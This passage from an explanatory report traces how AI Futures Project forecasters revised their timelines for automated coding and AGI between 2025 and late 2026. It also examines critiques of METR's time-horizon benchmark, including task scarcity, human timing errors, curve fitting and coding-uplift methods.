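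Only about 0.6 years of the shift, or about 12%, came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the team had expected. The comparison left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50%, which would probably have made METR's contribution to the delay even smaller. The team said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

This breakdown describes Lifland's forecast for SC and does not necessarily apply to Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI. Kokotajlo had already made most of his revision by August, but in December he cited the model as a reason for his longer timelines. His intuition was that an AC was no more than five years away, and that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two. Where this intuition conflicted with the model, he thought the intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

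He therefore kept the model's median for AGI and widened the range around it, giving a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050. The project recorded his January 2026 median as December 2030.

Kokotajlo also tested how much the result depended on the shape of METR's trend. When he assumed purely exponential growth and left his other settings unchanged, the AC date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the doubling time since 2024, about four months, would continue, the date was 2030. He was not sure the other settings should stay the same, since a different curve might also change the horizon an AC needs.

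He thought theory favored superexponential growth, but he did not think the recent speed-up showed that it had begun. Progress had also accelerated on other benchmarks, where there was no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth. A more likely cause was that companies had begun rapidly expanding reinforcement learning in 2024.

That expansion could not continue at the same pace. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, a company can increase that share's compute tenfold by raising the total by 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses half, another tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much compute overall. Kokotajlo expected the growth rate to fall back towards its long-run average around when reinforcement learning came to use most of the training compute, which might already have happened.

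Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, though he still found it plausible that the steep final rise was beginning. If horizons kept growing at their current pace, he would move his date earlier. He also had private information that pointed towards shorter timelines, and he expected to shorten his own in his next revision.

Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 for superintelligence. But 2027 had been the authors' most likely year, while the new dates came from running the model with Lifland's median inputs, the default on the project's website. The AI Futures Project objected to the same comparison in other newspapers, but admitted that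 it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It then changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years.

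## December 2025 to November 2026: objections to the measure, and a return to earlier dates

When Kokotajlo published his December 2025 forecast, he wrote that he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend. He did not know how the trend would continue, what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or how long METR could keep measuring. Others, including researchers at METR, were also raising objections. Four months later, Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier again, largely because of the same trend.

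### Too few long tasks

In December 2025, the critique *How to game the METR plot* reported that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite take a person between one and four hours. Frontier models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025, so solving one or two more of those tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but on none of the six lasting two to four, and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes.

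METR had also published descriptions of many tasks, so a company could train its models on similar ones. Many of the tasks involve cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, which companies want their models to be good at regardless of METR's graph, and progress there may not carry over to other work. The critic did not accuse anyone of training on similar tasks to look good on the graph.

METR later checked whether models did better on the tasks it had made public. For most models, leaving those tasks out changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported a larger change for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of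 the public tasks, and METR suspected that the gap mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. A 40% cut is about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress if horizons double every four months.

In January 2026, METR adopted a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which only partly solved the problem. METR had measured how long humans took on just five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

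On the new suite, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the long-run figure stayed at about 196 days. Time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, and those for several newer models rose, which made the recent trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that some of the extra speed came from the choice of tasks. Most of the new estimates still fell within the old error bars.

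The larger suite was soon too easy as well. Claude Opus 4.6's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted a frontier horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought that looked much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

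Kokotajlo had expected this. Longer tasks cost far more to build and to time people on, and he worried that METR would have almost given up by 2027, leaving nobody able to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or rising towards infinity. In an April 2026 discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR researcher said that collecting even the incomplete set of human times had taken several researcher-years. The researcher expected long tasks to become both harder to build and less informative, since few real tasks of more than 16 hours are fully self-contained. The researcher thought METR might later be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times more productive, but not whether an AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

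In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published results from a suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Frontier models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown more likely than not within a year or two, but none had appeared yet.

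### Human times and the fitted curve

Kokotajlo also understood that METR had tended to time more skilled people on the longer tasks. Because skilled people finish sooner, those tasks would be rated too short, and the measure would understate the newest models' horizons. True growth would then be even faster than the graph shows.

This bias remains untested. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several other problems with the human times, then asked METR for the data needed to check this one. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long, for example, doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate.

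Other errors probably inflate the newest models' scores. METR found that about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed times. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that correcting for this could lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

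Kokotajlo also listed a flaw in the curve METR fits to each model's results, which is that a model can get better at some tasks and receive a shorter horizon. If a strong model fails a few very short tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and a flatter curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

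Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR had also been using a penalty term by mistake, and removing it in March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 80% figures, which were probably too low, matter more for Kokotajlo's forecast because his model sets its requirement for an automated coder at that success rate.

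A METR researcher replied to *How to game the METR plot* that many curves other than the logistic produce the same exponential trend, and the critic came to agree. The critic still worried about tasks that match what companies are trying to improve.

Another problem is that multiplying task length by a given factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relationship between length and difficulty to curve and refitted it to the results of 26 AI models. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

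Frontier models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so it may account for part of the speed-up METR found in 2024. It cannot account for the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, which were released less than a year apart. Between those two models, the 50% horizon rose from about one hour to 12 hours, doubling roughly every three months. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length in that range.

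### From benchmark tasks to an automated coder

METR's tasks are self-contained, unlike most work at an AI company. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argued that METR should have led with its results on the messier half of the original tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's graph with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

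METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations had already put horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but METR had found similar exponential trends across domains. If the horizon for real engineering were 33 times shorter than METR's but grew at the same rate, it would reach any given length only about five doublings later, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's more damaging claim is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than in the extrapolations. If the gap kept widening, the delay would be much longer. However, this claim covers only four months, and Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capability.

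Even a perfect measurement would not show how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, or almost three and a half years of progress at a constant four months per doubling. METR questioned what such a long horizon would mean. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. None of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so METR can't use them to tell which is true.

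The shape of the curve, which titotal had criticised in the earlier model, adds more uncertainty. METR pointed out that changing how much easier each doubling is than the last could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's new model to anywhere from 2028 to 2050. In the same note, METR still defended the long-run growth rate and the straight-line projection of a one-month horizon around 2030. Most of the errors in individual measurements would not change those conclusions. Predicting when an automated coder will arrive also requires assumptions about the threshold and the curve, which measuring the same tasks more carefully would not supply.

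### The April 2026 revision

Kokotajlo had said in December that he would shorten his timelines if horizons kept growing at their recent pace. They did. On the new suite, Gemini 3 Pro had a 50% horizon of about 3.7 hours, GPT-5.2 about 5.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12, in figures collected by Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*

In April he moved his median for the automated coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described his main changes.

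| | Before | April 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time | 5.5 months | 4 months | METR's data, with some judgement |
| 80% horizon required for AC | 3 years | 1 year | Judgement, after Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Median date for AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Result |

Measurements clearly supported the shorter doubling time, since the new suite showed a faster trend and the new models stayed on it. Kokotajlo still had to choose which part of the data to use. His four-month doubling time is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023 but longer than its figure for the period since 2024, which was about three months. Lifland chose 4.5 months based on the same evidence.

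Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, not because of any measurement. That may have been sensible, since what a model with a given horizon can do is some guide to what a model with a longer horizon could do. But one strong model therefore affected his forecast twice, by adding a point to the trend and by leading him to lower the level the trend had to reach.

A rough calculation indicates how much each change mattered. Starting from an 80% horizon of one hour, reaching three working years takes about 12.6 doublings, and reaching one year takes 11. If the doubling time stays constant, cutting it from 5.5 months to four brings the three-year horizon 19 months closer, and lowering the requirement to one year brings the date forward another six months. The shorter doubling time therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the change. These figures are not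 forecasts, because in the full model later doublings are also easier and AI speeds up research.

As further evidence, the project mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and that some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respected still expected automated AI research sooner than they did. Lifland moved his AC median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. This put Kokotajlo's at roughly mid-2029 and reversed more than half of the delay he had added during 2025.

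### Why coding uplift took over

In August 2026 the project stopped relying on time horizons alone to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. It added two methods, one based on AI company revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. It gave coding uplift the most weight.

Kokotajlo had wanted to do this in December but lacked the data. Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about, and the level of uplift that corresponds to an automated coder is easier to estimate than the corresponding time horizon, which might not be finite. The forecasters also expected growth in uplift to be closer to exponential, so the result would depend less on how sharply the curve bends. Time horizons are still easier to measure.

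The simplest version of the method extrapolates uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means no speed-up. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at AC and *T* the doubling time, the wait is

T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, uplift when an automated coder arrives at 20, and the doubling time at five months. That gives about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds only about three and a half months.

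The current level of uplift, from which the new method starts, is much less certain. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April had reported an average uplift of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a current uplift of 1.2 would put AC in spring 2029, and one of 4 in autumn 2027.

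Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, but the project acknowledged that its forecasters might have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Overall, the timelines became only slightly shorter. From then on, the forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

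### Checking the 2025 delay against AI 2027

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events, which gave the project another way to judge whether Kokotajlo had been right to delay his date in 2025. It found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, the scenario had expected a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, though, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

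METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model's central path and 0.66 times as fast as the erroneous curve on the scenario's website. But the scenario as a whole had still predicted faster progress than occurred, which supports somewhat later dates.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After adjusting for the slower growth they expected in computing power and research staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was still 2029 at the time, later than both starting dates.

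By August the project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, so faster progress may not explain the whole rise. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. By this measure, Kokotajlo was right in 2025 to expect events to happen later than in the scenario, but by the end of the year he had moved his date too far into the future.

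### November 2026

A different kind of METR study prompted the next revision. METR had examined AI research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

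All the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' probabilities for AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

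Lifland and colleagues called the study their biggest single source of evidence, but outsiders can check little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR published its new time-horizon results ten days after the forecast, too late to have influenced it.
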